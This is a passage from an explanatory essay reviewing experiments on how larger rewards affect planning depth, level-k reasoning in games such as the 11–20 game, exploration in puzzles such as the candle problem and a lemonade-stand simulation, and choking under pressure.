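| 3 | 2 seconds | No | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 10 seconds | No | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In every experiment, players relied less on planning in rounds that required thinking two steps ahead. In the experiments where planning raised earnings, they also earned less in those rounds, so they gave up money to avoid the effort.

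Players might have been unable to keep track of all the routes. To test this, the researchers trained players more thoroughly in the second experiment and sometimes put a diamond worth 200 points on one planet. Players who knew the routes could reach it every time. On average, they chose the right station in 88% of complex diamond rounds. Even those who never made a mistake in diamond rounds planned less in ordinary complex rounds than in simple ones, so they evidently knew how to plan two steps ahead but often chose not to.

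The diamond rounds may also show an effect of stakes, since people who planned correctly for 200 points did not always do so in ordinary rounds, where a planet was worth 9 points at most. But diamond rounds were also easier, because players could see which planet to aim for and didn't have to remember which one had been giving more points.

In the last two experiments, Kool and colleagues changed the rewards so that planning brought no advantage. Players planned less than in the second experiment, but their weights stayed around one half, which doesn't fit neatly with the cost-benefit account. If planning takes effort and earns nothing, they should have stopped planning entirely. They may not have noticed that it was useless, or they may have kept up a general habit of thinking ahead that helps them elsewhere.

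Planning can also become more costly later, if things go wrong and a person has to plan again. *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which actions usually, but not always, had their expected result. Participants saved effort by planning only for the most likely result, which left them without a plan whenever something unlikely happened. The researchers varied the cost of making a new plan.

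Participants looked fewer steps ahead when replanning cost more, although one might expect them to plan more thoroughly at the start to avoid replanning. Sass and colleagues interpret this as a way of limiting the total cost of planning, since a long plan is more likely to fail and waste the effort that went into it. Their experiment varied cost, as the 2018 spaceship experiments did, but it measured planning depth more directly, by finding which number of steps best explained people's choices.

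Ignoring unlikely outcomes matters when stakes are high, because a rare outcome may ruin a plan. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* reports that people in a related three-step task also left unlikely branches out of their plans and looked fewer steps ahead to save effort. Neither experiment tested whether larger rewards would make people consider those branches.

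### Problems that reward more thought

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) varied how much planning a problem required, from one to eight subgoals, without changing pay or effort. People tended to begin with the shortest plan that would work, instead of planning to the same depth every time. They can therefore plan further ahead when they need to, without any increase in pay.

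Practice can teach people when planning is useful. In the new spaceship game, planning helps most when the starting pair of ships keeps changing, because habits learned with one pair don't carry over to the other. In *When models matter* (2026), players who had practised with frequent changes planned more in a later test than players who had mostly seen the same pair several times in a row.

People also think less when the future is unpredictable. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026), people chose a path down a triangle of treasure chests, each labelled with 1 to 9 points. Each of the three experiments had 100 people and added a different kind of uncertainty. A label could be meaningless, the chests further down could change as the player moved, or the game could send the player left when she had chosen right. In all three,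 people took less time over their first choice as the uncertainty increased. This makes sense, because careful planning helps little if chance decides the result.

People with less time did not necessarily plan fewer steps ahead. Lei and colleagues compared two kinds of model. In one, uncertainty changes how many rows ahead people look, and in the other, it changes how strongly they respond to differences between the paths. In the models that best predicted people's choices, uncertainty made people less sensitive to these differences but did not change how many rows ahead they looked. If higher stakes work similarly, they could make people choose more carefully without making them look further ahead.

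### Thinking time in chess

Chess is a much harder planning problem than any of these games, and online players leave a record of how long they take over every move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looks best after a very shallow search and the move that looks best after a search 15 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. The benefit of thinking is the difference between the two moves in the chance of winning:

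benefit = (chance of winning after the deep-search move) − (chance of winning after the shallow-search move).

If both searches find the same move, the benefit is zero.

Chess players thought longer when the benefit was larger. In games with one minute per player, they spent about 0.67 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In ten-minute games, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time to the benefit more closely, so knowing when to think may be part of chess skill.

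A player can't know how much thinking will help until she has done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the benefit she could expect, given how uncertain the quick judgment of each move was. This expected benefit predicted thinking time even in positions where a deep search would not have changed the best move. The students in Basel also couldn't know beforehand how much effort on their card decks would help.

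These results compare positions where thinking helps with positions where it doesn't. The prize for winning the game was the same throughout. The researchers also observed games as people played them, and positions where thinking helps may be more confusing in other ways. People can also be slow to decide when little depends on the choice, as Moffatt found with lotteries.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025), avoided some of this difficulty by following two positions that came up thousands of times. In one, the obvious move was already the best. In the other, a deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower games took longer over both positions, but the increase was much larger in the second, where thinking could help, and their moves improved only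 there. The games differed in how much players gave up by thinking longer, because a minute is a much larger share of a three-minute game than of a fifteen-minute one. The players had chosen the length of their games, so those in slow games may also have been people who like to think.

Thinking time doesn't show how many moves ahead a player looked. Kuperwajs and colleagues summarise an experiment that estimated this in a simpler game, four-in-a-row, by fitting a model to the choices people made under different time limits per move. People with more time planned further ahead, but they didn't play any better, possibly because they also overlooked more of what was on the board.

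## Do people reason more steps ahead about an opponent?

In some contests, such as sealed-bid auctions, people choose at the same time and have to guess what their opponents will do. Level-k reasoning is one account of how they guess, where k is the number of steps a person takes. A level-0 player picks something obvious without thinking about her opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on.

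Arad and Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game in 2012 to make these steps visible. Two players each ask for a whole number of tokens from 11 to 20, and each gets what she asks for. A player who asks for one token less than her opponent gets a bonus, usually 20 tokens. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, added a rule that two players who ask for the same number get 10 extra tokens each. The table shows what a player earns in their version.

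| She asks for | Opponent asks for 20 | Opponent asks for 19 | Opponent asks for 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 (level 1) | 39 | 29 | 19 |
| 18 (level 2) | 18 | 38 | 28 |
| 17 (level 3) | 17 | 17 | 37 |

A player who ignores her opponent asks for 20, the largest amount she can be sure of. If she takes one step, she realises that her opponent may also ask for 20, in which case asking for 19 earns her 39 tokens instead of 30. After two steps, she realises that her opponent may ask for 19 too, so she asks for 18, which would earn her 38. A third step leads her to 17, and the chain continues down to 11. In the original game, the best reply to 11 is 20, so the chain starts again, and a player who asks for 19 may have taken one step or eleven. The payment for a tie removes this ambiguity because it makes 11 the best reply to 11.

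Few people reason many steps ahead about an opponent. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), Arad and Rubinstein concluded that a mixture of reasoning at levels 0 to 3 and some random choices best explained their results.

### When another step is worth taking

Alaoui and Penta apply the cost-benefit rule to these steps in a model published in 2016. A player who has taken k steps stops if the effort of the next one, c(k+1), is greater than its value, v(k+1). The effort differs from person to person, while the value depends only on the payoffs.

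One of their measures of the value of thinking further is the most a player could gain, across all her opponent's possible choices, by switching from her current choice to the best reply. Someone about to ask for 20 would gain most if her opponent asked for 19. She could then ask for 18 and earn 38 tokens instead of 20, so the value is 18 tokens. If the bonus is 80 tokens instead of 20, the value rises to 78. Suppose her first four steps of reasoning take effort worth 5, 15, 50 and 100 tokens to her. With the small bonus she stops after two steps and asks for 18, and with the large one she takes a third step and asks for 17.

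The effect of higher stakes depends on how the effort changes from step to step. Once a player spots the pattern, further steps take almost no effort, so a slightly larger bonus could lead her all the way to 11. Another player may be unable to imagine the next step, in which case no bonus will help her. The player in this model can't know what she hasn't thought of yet, so she looks only one step ahead and may stop too early.

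The number a player chooses also depends on what she expects from her opponent. Even if she understands five steps, she should ask for 18 if she thinks her opponent will ask for 19. The Berlin School of Economics describes a theory by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler in which it is likewise rational to stop early if you expect others to.

Alaoui and Penta tested their model on 120 students in Barcelona, who played many rounds against changing opponents and saw no results until the end. The bonus was worth €1 in some rounds and €4 in others, and the experimenters paid for one round in six. Half the students knew whether each opponent studied sciences or humanities, and the other half knew whether the opponent had scored high or low on a test of logic and strategy.

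The larger bonus led students to ask for lower numbers against every kind of opponent. Among science students and high scorers, the average request fell from 17.3–18.0 to 16.8–17.1, depending on the opponent. Among humanities students and low scorers, it fell from about 16.9 to about 15.6. In the model's terms, students reasoned between half a step and one and a half steps further.

But a lower average doesn't have to mean deeper reasoning. Random requests would average 15.5, almost exactly the average for humanities students and low scorers with the large bonus. Their most common requests with that bonus were 18 and 17, so they can't all have been choosing at random, but an increase in confused choices would also have lowered the average. Lower requests also didn't earn more. The most profitable request was usually 17 or 18, and a request for 11 would have earned the least in nearly every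 version.

### Thinking harder or expecting the opponent to

In these rounds the bonus rose for both players. A student who switched from 18 to 17 may have thought harder, or she may have understood the game equally well before and expected a better-paid opponent to reason more steps ahead. Raising only her own bonus wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because she might expect her opponent to anticipate its effect on her and adjust.

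*Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) introduced the replacement method to separate the two explanations. Suppose Bob plays against someone else, with both playing for the small bonus. Ann then plays for the large bonus against the number Bob chose in that game. She knows her bonus can't have influenced Bob, so if she asks for a lower number than before, her own larger bonus must be the reason. Next, Ann plays against someone who also has the large bonus. Any further change must come from what she expects of a better-paid opponent.

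Sixty students who knew nothing about their opponents' ability played each version. They asked for lower numbers when only their own bonus rose, but the change was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.054). When their opponents' bonus rose as well, their requests fell by another 0.55 on average (p = 0.023).

The method gave different results for 40 of the students in the earlier experiment. Science students and high scorers who faced opponents from their own group lowered their requests by 0.74 when only their own bonus rose, but did not change them significantly when their opponents' bonus rose too. Humanities students and low scorers did not respond significantly to either change. In the journal version of this work, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) describe level-k behaviour as depending on both understanding and beliefs. The working paper tested too few students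 to show how much each contributes.

People can respond even to their own bonus without any extra thought. Suppose Ann believes there is a 45% chance that Bob will ask for 20 and a 55% chance that he will ask for 19. With a bonus of 20 tokens, she earns 33.5 on average by asking for 19 and 29 by asking for 18. With a bonus of 80, she earns 60.5 by asking for 19 and 62 by asking for 18. She should therefore switch to 18 when the bonus rises, even though she expects the same of Bob and has reasoned no further ahead. With the larger bonus, the better chance of undercutting Bob is worth more than the extra token and the possible payment for a tie that she would get by asking for 19.

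Some evidence suggests that this happened. Alaoui and Penta taught the 60 students how perfectly logical players would reason their way down to 11, then had them play against numbers that other students had chosen without the lesson. If poor understanding had been holding the students back, they should have asked for lower numbers after the lesson. Their requests did not change significantly, so they had probably been choosing mainly based on what they expected from their opponents. But in that case, thinking harder for a larger bonus shouldn't have changed their requests either.

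The lesson did affect requests in the earlier experiment, where students knew which group their opponents belonged to. Humanities students and low scorers lowered their requests by 1.92 against science students and high scorers, and by 0.85 against their own group. Science students and high scorers changed their requests significantly only against their own group, by 0.71. Limited understanding seems to keep people from reasoning more steps ahead mainly when they face opponents they consider capable.

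### Forty times the stakes in two games

Experimenters can avoid the problem in Ann's example by multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the best reply to any given belief unchanged. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, did this online with 834 Americans in January 2020. They added another 880 in January 2026 and reported the combined results that March. Each participant received $2 and made one paid decision. Her payoff in the game was her percentage chance of winning a bonus of either 50 cents or $20, so the high bonus was 40 times the low one.

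The researchers randomly assigned each participant's bonus, her opponent's bonus and which of two games she played. They also used a form of the replacement method, so a participant's bonus could not influence the opponent who determined her payoff. The table shows a participant's chance of winning in the harder game, in percent.

| Her choice | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
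|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

D is a dominated choice because C is better whatever the opponent does. A player who expects her opponent to choose at random should choose C, which then wins 40% of the time. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so C, B and A are the level 1, level 2 and level 3 choices. Game theorists reach A by elimination. If neither player would choose D, B is always better than C, and if neither would also choose C, A is always better than B.

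The simpler game differs only in that A wins 80% of the time against C and B wins 80% of the time against D. As a result, C is also dominated, B becomes the level-1 choice, and a player needs only two steps to reach A.

| Game | Own bonus | Opponent's bonus | A | B | C | D | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | Low | Low | 32% | 40% | 17% | 11% | 66 |
| Simpler | Low | High | 37% | 36% | 15% | 12% | 62 |
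| Simpler | High | Low | 50% | 35% | 9% | 6% | 82 |
| Simpler | High | High | 57% | 28% | 9% | 6% | 97 |
| Harder | Low | Low | 14% | 32% | 43% | 11% | 55 |
| Harder | Low | High | 16% | 34% | 38% | 12% | 70 |
| Harder | High | Low | 14% | 43% | 37% | 6% | 94 |
| Harder | High | High | 15% | 48% | 30% | 6% | 114 |

Raising participants' own bonus increased response times by over 40% in both games, similar to the 39% rise in Nairobi. It also reduced dominated choices by 13 percentage points in the simpler game and 5 in the harder one. The level-2 choice became more common in both games. In the simpler game, this choice is A, which is also the solution, and its share rose by about 20 points. In the harder game, the level-2 choice is B, and the share choosing the solution, which is the level-3 choice, did not rise.

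Participants barely responded to their opponent's bonus, although they took almost 20% longer in the harder game when that bonus was high. They also estimated how likely their opponent was to make each choice. In the simpler game, they considered A only about 2 percentage points more likely when their opponent had the high bonus, but opponents chose it 57% of the time with the high bonus and 32% with the low one. Participants therefore greatly underestimated how much money would change other people's choices. This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the 60 students in Barcelona, who responded at least as clearly to their opponents' bonus as to their own.

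Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that the benefit of higher pay depends on how complex the game is. But the level-3 result in the harder game isn't good evidence that people couldn't reason that far, because A was not the most profitable choice. Against the choices made by opponents with the low bonus, B would have won 48% of the time and A 34%. Against those made by opponents with the high bonus, B would have won 46% of the time and A 44%. A participant who worked out the solution and then considered what most people would do should have chosen B instead. In both games, the higher bonus moved people towards the choice most likely to win.

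Some of this improvement came from people acting more sensibly on what they already believed. With the low bonus, 40–50% of participants chose the best reply to their own predictions, compared with 60–70% with the high bonus. Their predictions also improved, so the high bonus probably both reduced careless mistakes and made them think more about their opponents.

Among people with the same bonus, those who took longer made better choices. When Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves control for response time, the effect of a person's own bonus on choosing the most profitable option shrinks by about 30% in both games. If the extra time itself improved choices, it would explain that share of the effect, and the rest may have come from concentrating harder. But people who are good at such games may also be more willing to spend time on them, in which case the extra time explains less.

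The 2020 instructions displayed the bonus prominently, so participants could have guessed that the researchers expected them to try harder for $20. The researchers made it less prominent in 2026, and the effects were similar.

### Do longer times mean more steps?

In *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020) extend Alaoui and Penta's model by assuming that each step of reasoning takes time, so people who take more steps should take longer. They also assume that people complete each step faster when more money is at stake, because people decide quickly when one option is clearly better, as Moffatt found with lotteries. A larger bonus could then lengthen deliberation by adding steps or shorten it by speeding up each one.

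In Cologne, 128 students played several versions of the 11–20 game, with a bonus of 50 cents or €1. Each student chose one of ten boxes in a row, received the amount in it, and earned the bonus if it was just to the left of their opponent's box. The rightmost box always held 20 points and represented level 0. The amounts in the other boxes differed between versions, but the best reply to each box stayed the same. Each version had two forms. The table gives the amounts for the form in which students gave up fewer points by moving away from the 20-point box, but the results combine both forms.

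| Version | Sure amounts from level 0 to level 9 | Average level, small → large bonus | Effect of large bonus on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20, 19, 18, and so on down to 11 | 1.51 → 1.71 | 2.4 seconds shorter |
| Flat | 20, then 17 in every other box | 1.46 → 1.58 | 1.9 seconds longer |
| Extreme | 20, then 11, 12, and so on up to 19 | 3.12 → 3.30 (not significant) | No clear change |

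Doubling the bonus raised the average level slightly in the baseline and flat versions. It also changed decision times substantially, relative to an average of about 10 seconds, but in opposite directions in the two versions. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's model allows for either direction, so total time is a weak test of it. A sharper prediction is that each additional level should take less extra time when the bonus is large. The evidence for this was borderline in the baseline version (p = 0.058) and weaker when they compared each student only with herself. In the flat version there was none.

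Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves reanalysed the same data and found that the larger bonus increased deliberation time on average, although it made students faster in the cheaper form of the baseline version and slower in the other. The order of the games may explain some of the disagreement, because students became about a second faster with every round. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier adjusted for this, but Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves mention no such adjustment.

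The model fits the extreme version worst. Between 25% and 33% of students chose one of the two leftmost boxes, which would require eight or nine steps of reasoning. Yet they took no longer than students who chose boxes closer to level 0, except that students who took the 20 points were faster. A simpler explanation is that they wanted the largest sure amount that still gave them a chance of the bonus, in which case their choices alone would overstate how many steps ahead they reasoned.

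Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also had the students play the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random picks average 50, so a level-1 player chooses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. Players took about five seconds longer for each additional level, as expected if they were working through the steps. But people who reason deeply in this game may not do so in others. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.02) between people's choices in a beauty contest and in versions of the 11–20 game. The messages they wrote to a team-mate about their reasoning were somewhat more consistent across games.

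## Do larger rewards make people try more varied solutions?

A player who thinks harder in the 11–20 game repeats one operation, finding the best reply to the last number. Other problems call for a different approach, and a person can work on them for a long time without trying one. A cook whose sauce keeps splitting can stir it more carefully, or she can change the recipe. Economists call making the most of a familiar method exploitation and trying a new one exploration. A larger reward gives the cook more reason to look for a better recipe, but it can also make her lose more if an experiment fails.

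Response times can't show whether people tried different solutions or spent longer on the same one. Researchers who study exploration therefore use puzzles that the obvious method won't solve, or games that record every option people try.

### Puzzles that defeat the obvious method

In the candle problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945, participants get a candle, a box of tacks and a book of matches, and have to fix the candle to a wall so that it burns without dripping wax on the table. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Many people miss this because they see the box only as a container for the tacks, a mental block known as functional fixedness. People think of using the box more easily if it is empty and the tacks are lying beside it.

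Sam Glucksberg tested the effect of money on both versions in 1962 (described in Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik, 2013, *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*). Participants had 15 minutes. Some worked without a prize, while others could win $5 for being among the fastest quarter or $20 for being the fastest. The table shows the results Camerer and Hogarth report, first without prizes and then with them.

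| Version | Number who solved it | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tacks beside the box | 26 → 30 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Tacks in the box | 22 → 16 | 7.4 → 11.1 |

Prizes helped when the solution was easy to see and hurt when people had to stop thinking of the box as a container. Glucksberg found a similar pattern when people had to recognise words. Prizes cut the time they needed for familiar words such as "church" from 47 to 34 seconds, but raised it from 152 to 200 seconds for less familiar ones such as "vignette". People in a hurry may keep guessing common words, just as they may keep seeing the box as a container. But prizes could also have slowed people down by making them tense, so the results don't prove that prizes made them consider fewer ideas.

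In McGraw and McCullers' 1979 experiment, where pay slowed people down, participants solved puzzles about measuring out water. In a typical problem, a person has jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and needs exactly 100 litres. She can fill the 127-litre jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-litre jug once and the 3-litre jug twice. After nine similar problems, participants got one that needed a different solution. For example, with jugs of 28, 76 and 3 litres and a target of 25, the old method leaves 42 litres, but she can fill the 28-litre jug and pour off 3 litres. Most of the available money was a bonus of about $2 for getting every answer right, which gave people a reason to stay with a method that had worked nine times.

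Barry Schwartz's 1982 experiment compared paying people for each success with paying them for working out why they had succeeded. Participants pressed levers, and a hidden rule determined which sequences counted as a success. Among people with earlier training on the task, those without performance pay discovered 80% of the rules, and those who could earn $1.62 per rule, in 1997 dollars, discovered 83%. But people who earned 1.6 cents for each success discovered only 63%, including those who could also earn the $1.62. New participants discovered 95% of the rules, and pay did not affect how many they found.

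Someone who already knows one successful sequence learns little by repeating it. To find the rule, she has to try others that may fail, and each failure costs her 1.6 cents. That is very little compared with $1.62, so careful calculation by the participants can't easily explain why those with both rewards did so badly. Schwartz attributed it to a stereotyped response that the trained participants had learned. Payment for each success may have kept them repeating it, and adding the much larger reward for discovery did not undo the harm.

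### Newer tests of the candle problem

Camerer and Hogarth encouraged others to try to replicate these harmful effects. Ramm and colleagues repeated the harder version of the candle problem with 79 people at the University of Bergen, who worked alone. The fastest solver could win 1,000 Norwegian kroner, about $170. With prizes, 72% solved the puzzle, compared with 77% without them, and solvers took 6.5 minutes instead of 5.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

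The result is weaker evidence against Glucksberg than it seems, because both differences were in the same direction as his. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error for the change in success rate runs from a fall of about 24 percentage points to a rise of about 14. Participants also got their matches in a box instead of a book, which may have made the puzzle easier because this second box could also hold the candle.

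Ramm and colleagues also gave the puzzle to 25 pairs of students. Every pair solved it, taking 3.0 minutes on average with prizes and 3.4 without. This difference was not significant either, but there is no sign that prizes hurt people who could exchange ideas.

Kleine (2021), in *No eureka! Incentives Hurt Creative Breakthrough Irrespective of the Incentives' Frame*, did find that pay made people worse at the candle problem. Presenting the money as something to lose rather than something to win made no significant difference. *Performance Incentives, Divergent Thinking Training, and Creative Problem Solving*, which used other insight problems, also found that people without training in divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas) did worse when paid for performance than when paid a flat wage. Training improved the results of people on performance pay, which fits Camerer and Hogarth's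 view that effort helps only when people have suitable skills.

These studies make it plausible that performance pay does some harm when people work alone on a puzzle that needs a sudden insight, but the size of the harm is uncertain. They compare performance pay with no performance pay, so they don't show whether a large prize narrows people's thinking more than a small one.

### Bonuses in an escape room

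Few problems outside the laboratory depend on a single insight. An escape room requires several, along with a lot of ordinary searching, and a team usually has an hour to find the clues, combine them and get out. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* (Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example of a puzzle. The team finds a megaphone that plays three alarm sounds and a meter that measures volume. The readings for the three sounds are the combination to a padlock.

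The researchers worked with an escape-room company in Munich whose customers did not know they were part of an experiment. On randomly chosen days, staff offered each team €50, about €10 per person, for finishing within 45 minutes. The researchers then repeated the experiment with students, whom they paid to take part and assigned to teams of three. The table shows the results without and then with a bonus.

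| Teams | Finished within 45 minutes | Finished within 60 minutes | Hints in first 45 minutes | Hints in full hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 487 customer teams | 10% → 26% | 67% → 77% | 1.97 → 2.36 | 2.92 → 3.10 |
| 268 student teams | 5% → 11% | 48% → 60% | 2.33 → 3.17 | 3.74 → 4.11 |

The bonus more than doubled the share of teams that finished within 45 minutes, though neither increase in students' completion rates was quite significant (p = 0.08 and 0.06). Both groups finished about three minutes sooner on average. The improvement came from the money rather than the target. Staff told another 147 customer teams that 45 minutes was a very good result but offered them no bonus, and those teams were no faster than usual.

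The bonus's effect on how many approaches teams tried is less clear. Every team could ask for up to five hints without affecting the bonus, and Englmaier and colleagues treat requests for hints as a sign that a team was exploring less on its own. The bonus did not significantly increase customers' requests for hints once the researchers adjusted for differences between teams, staff and weeks, but students offered the bonus asked for about 0.8 more in the first 45 minutes. The researchers conclude that money reduced exploration among people who had not chosen the activity, whereas customers had paid to solve the puzzles and wanted to do it themselves.

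However, hints are a doubtful measure of exploration, because a team may ask for one after trying five ideas or none. Teams that work faster also reach more puzzles in the first 45 minutes, so they have more chances to get stuck. The students' smaller increase over the full hour, about a third of a hint, may therefore better reflect how much their willingness to explore changed.

The bonus may also have worked by changing how teams organised themselves. Students with a bonus expressed a stronger wish for a leader. In another experiment, with 281 customer teams, staff encouraged some teams to choose a leader, and this improved performance about as much as the bonus had. A team with a leader might try more ideas because its members divide up the work, even if each person thinks no more broadly than before.

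The evidence from other creative tasks is also mixed. Englmaier and colleagues describe the effects of incentives in several experiments on generating ideas and other creative work as mostly positive. *The Role of Incentives in Sustaining High-Creativity Production Over Time* cites a 2012 review by Byron and Khazanchi and describes the findings in this field as varying widely. It also points out that a single laboratory session can't capture the unfocused attention that seems to keep people creative over longer periods. For example, a 15-minute task can't record the ideas someone has on a walk the next day.

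### Paying for profits or for discoveries

Ederer and Manso measured exploration more directly in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, participants chose the stand's location, the lemonade's price and colour, and how much lemon and sugar to use, from over six million possible combinations. They then saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback, such as that the lemonade was too sweet.

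A letter from the previous manager recommended selling expensive green lemonade, with a lot of lemon and little sugar, in the business district. He added that he had never tried another location. The best plan was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade outside the school. But anyone who moved to the school had to make large changes to at least two other parts of his plan before earning as much as he had, so exploring was likely to cost money at first.

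The researchers randomly gave 144 people one of three contracts. The fixed-pay contract paid 50 francs (50 US cents) a round. The performance contract paid half of the profits from all 20 rounds. The "exploration contract" paid nothing for the first ten rounds and half of the profits from the last ten, so early failures did not reduce pay.

| | Fixed pay | Performance pay | Exploration contract |
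|---|---|---|---|
| Sold outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| Sold outside the business district, rounds 11–20 | 63% | 48% | 85% |
| Average time on the decision screen (seconds) | 24 | 30 | 31 |
| Average profit per round (francs) | 102 | 96 | 111 |
| Sold at the school in the final round | 60% | 40% | Over 80% |

People on performance pay spent 25% longer on their decisions than those on fixed pay, but they mostly used the time to fine-tune the manager's recipe. People on fixed pay explored more, but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of people with the exploration contract.

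The evidence that performance pay reduced exploration is much weaker than the evidence that the exploration contract increased it. The gap between 60% and 51% in the first ten rounds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and the larger gap in the last ten was only borderline significant (p = 0.10). The exploration contract differed clearly from both other contracts.

It also paid less on average than either of them, so the form of the reward, not its size, made people explore more. Suppose trying a new recipe loses a stand 40 francs of profit on average, but has a one-in-ten chance of revealing one that earns 40 francs more than the familiar recipe in every later round. With 19 rounds left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 40 × 19 = 76 francs, so the new recipe is worth trying. With nine rounds left, the expected gain is only 36 francs, which is less than the expected loss.

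Paying the seller a larger share of the profits doesn't change either answer, because it increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion. If s is her share, G the expected gain, L the expected loss and e the effort of thinking up a new recipe, she should try one when

sG > sL + e, or G − L > e/s.

With a larger share of profits, the effort of exploring matters less, so someone who would otherwise find it too tiresome may explore. But a larger share cannot make exploring worthwhile when the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. This differs from the search for offers, where each draw cost a fixed amount and higher stakes always justified more draws. The exploration contract removes the loss. Trying the new recipe in the first round costs the seller nothing, and she can expect half of 0.1 × 40 × 10, or 20 francs, from the ten paid rounds. Ederer and Manso did not vary the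 share of profits, so they did not test whether a larger share would change how much people explored.

The calculation also leaves out attitudes to risk. Among people on performance pay, the more risk-averse explored less and were less likely to end up at the school. If they explored less because they feared losing money, a larger share of the profits could make them explore even less. But the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes to risk, so some other trait may explain the difference.

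The threat of losing the job made people explore less. Another 71 people had the exploration contract but knew that the game would end after ten rounds if their total profit was below 800 francs, a target they could reach with the manager's recipe. In the first ten rounds, they sold outside the business district 47% of the time, compared with 82% without the threat. When people could expect 250 francs if the game ended early, they sold outside the district 59% of the time.

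One objection is that someone whose contract pays nothing for ten rounds may conclude that the experimenter wants her to explore. Ederer and Manso therefore showed 70 other people both the performance-pay and exploration contracts and rolled a die to decide which one each person got. Of those who got the exploration contract, 69% ended up at the school, and the researchers report that their main result held. It also held in a second game, about prospecting for gold, which let them control what people believed about their chances. In March 2025, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other universities began repeating the lemonade experiment in a trial registered as *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, which is due to end in April 2026.

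### When results keep changing

The best lemonade recipe stayed the same for all 20 rounds, but if conditions change, even someone who has found the best option needs to check the others from time to time. *Variability and harshness shape flexible strategy-use* (Pope-Caldwell, Deffner and colleagues, 2024) studied this with an online game about putting out forest fires. Players repeatedly chose one of four jars and poured its water into a tube, which released rain when full. In stable periods, the same jars stayed better than the others, while in variable periods the amount of water in each jar rose and fell sharply.

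In the first study, 100 people played for a flat fee. In the second, 199 people also earned 3 pence each time they filled the tube, which came to £1.55 on average. The researchers measured exploration by how often players left a jar just after it had given them plenty of water. In stable periods, the two studies did not clearly differ. In variable periods, players who were paid per fill left such jars less often. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1 to 19 percentage points, or from 0 to 14 when the tube leaked and players needed more water to fill it.

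These estimates are very uncertain. The researchers also used a learning model to estimate how willing players were to try jars other than the one that had seemed best so far. Money again seemed to reduce exploration in variable periods, but the intervals included zero. The paid and unpaid players came from separate studies and were not randomly assigned. Players averaged 39 years old in the paid study and 28 in the unpaid study, so age or some other difference could explain the result.

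The leak is a better test of stakes because every player faced the game both with and without it. In variable periods, the leak seemed to make people slightly less likely to leave a good jar, but the intervals for this effect also included zero. Less exploration did not lead to visibly worse choices. In variable periods, players chose the best jar about 43% of the time in the paid study and about 41% in the unpaid one.

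More variety can also do harm. In Hogarth and colleagues' two-cue prediction task, severe penalties led paid participants to experiment more and do worse. Outcomes depended partly on chance, so even someone who used the cues perfectly would sometimes be wrong. Penalties grew with the square of the error, so a large error reduced the score far more than a small one. Under severe penalties, participants who earned about 1 cent per point scored 301 on average, compared with 319 for unpaid participants. When penalties were mild, pay improved accuracy.

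Camerer and Hogarth suggest that incentives can make people overreact to feedback in tasks like this. After a large and costly miss, a person may feel that she has to change something, even if her method was sound. The seller at the lemonade stand could learn something about her recipe from a bad round, but a bad prediction in this experiment could be bad luck.

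## When do high stakes make people perform worse?

When more is at stake, people can do worse because they change a sound method. They can also perform worse than usual at something they know how to do, simply because a lot depends on the result. Psychologists call this choking under pressure. A professional golfer who misses an easy putt on the last green may have choked, but a beginner who misses it probably hasn't, because she often misses such putts.

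Many experiments on choking use audiences, cameras or small prizes. *Large stakes and big mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) tested whether very large payments can also make people choke. The researchers ran their main experiment in rural India, where they could afford to offer people most of a month's spending for a single game.

### Six games in rural India

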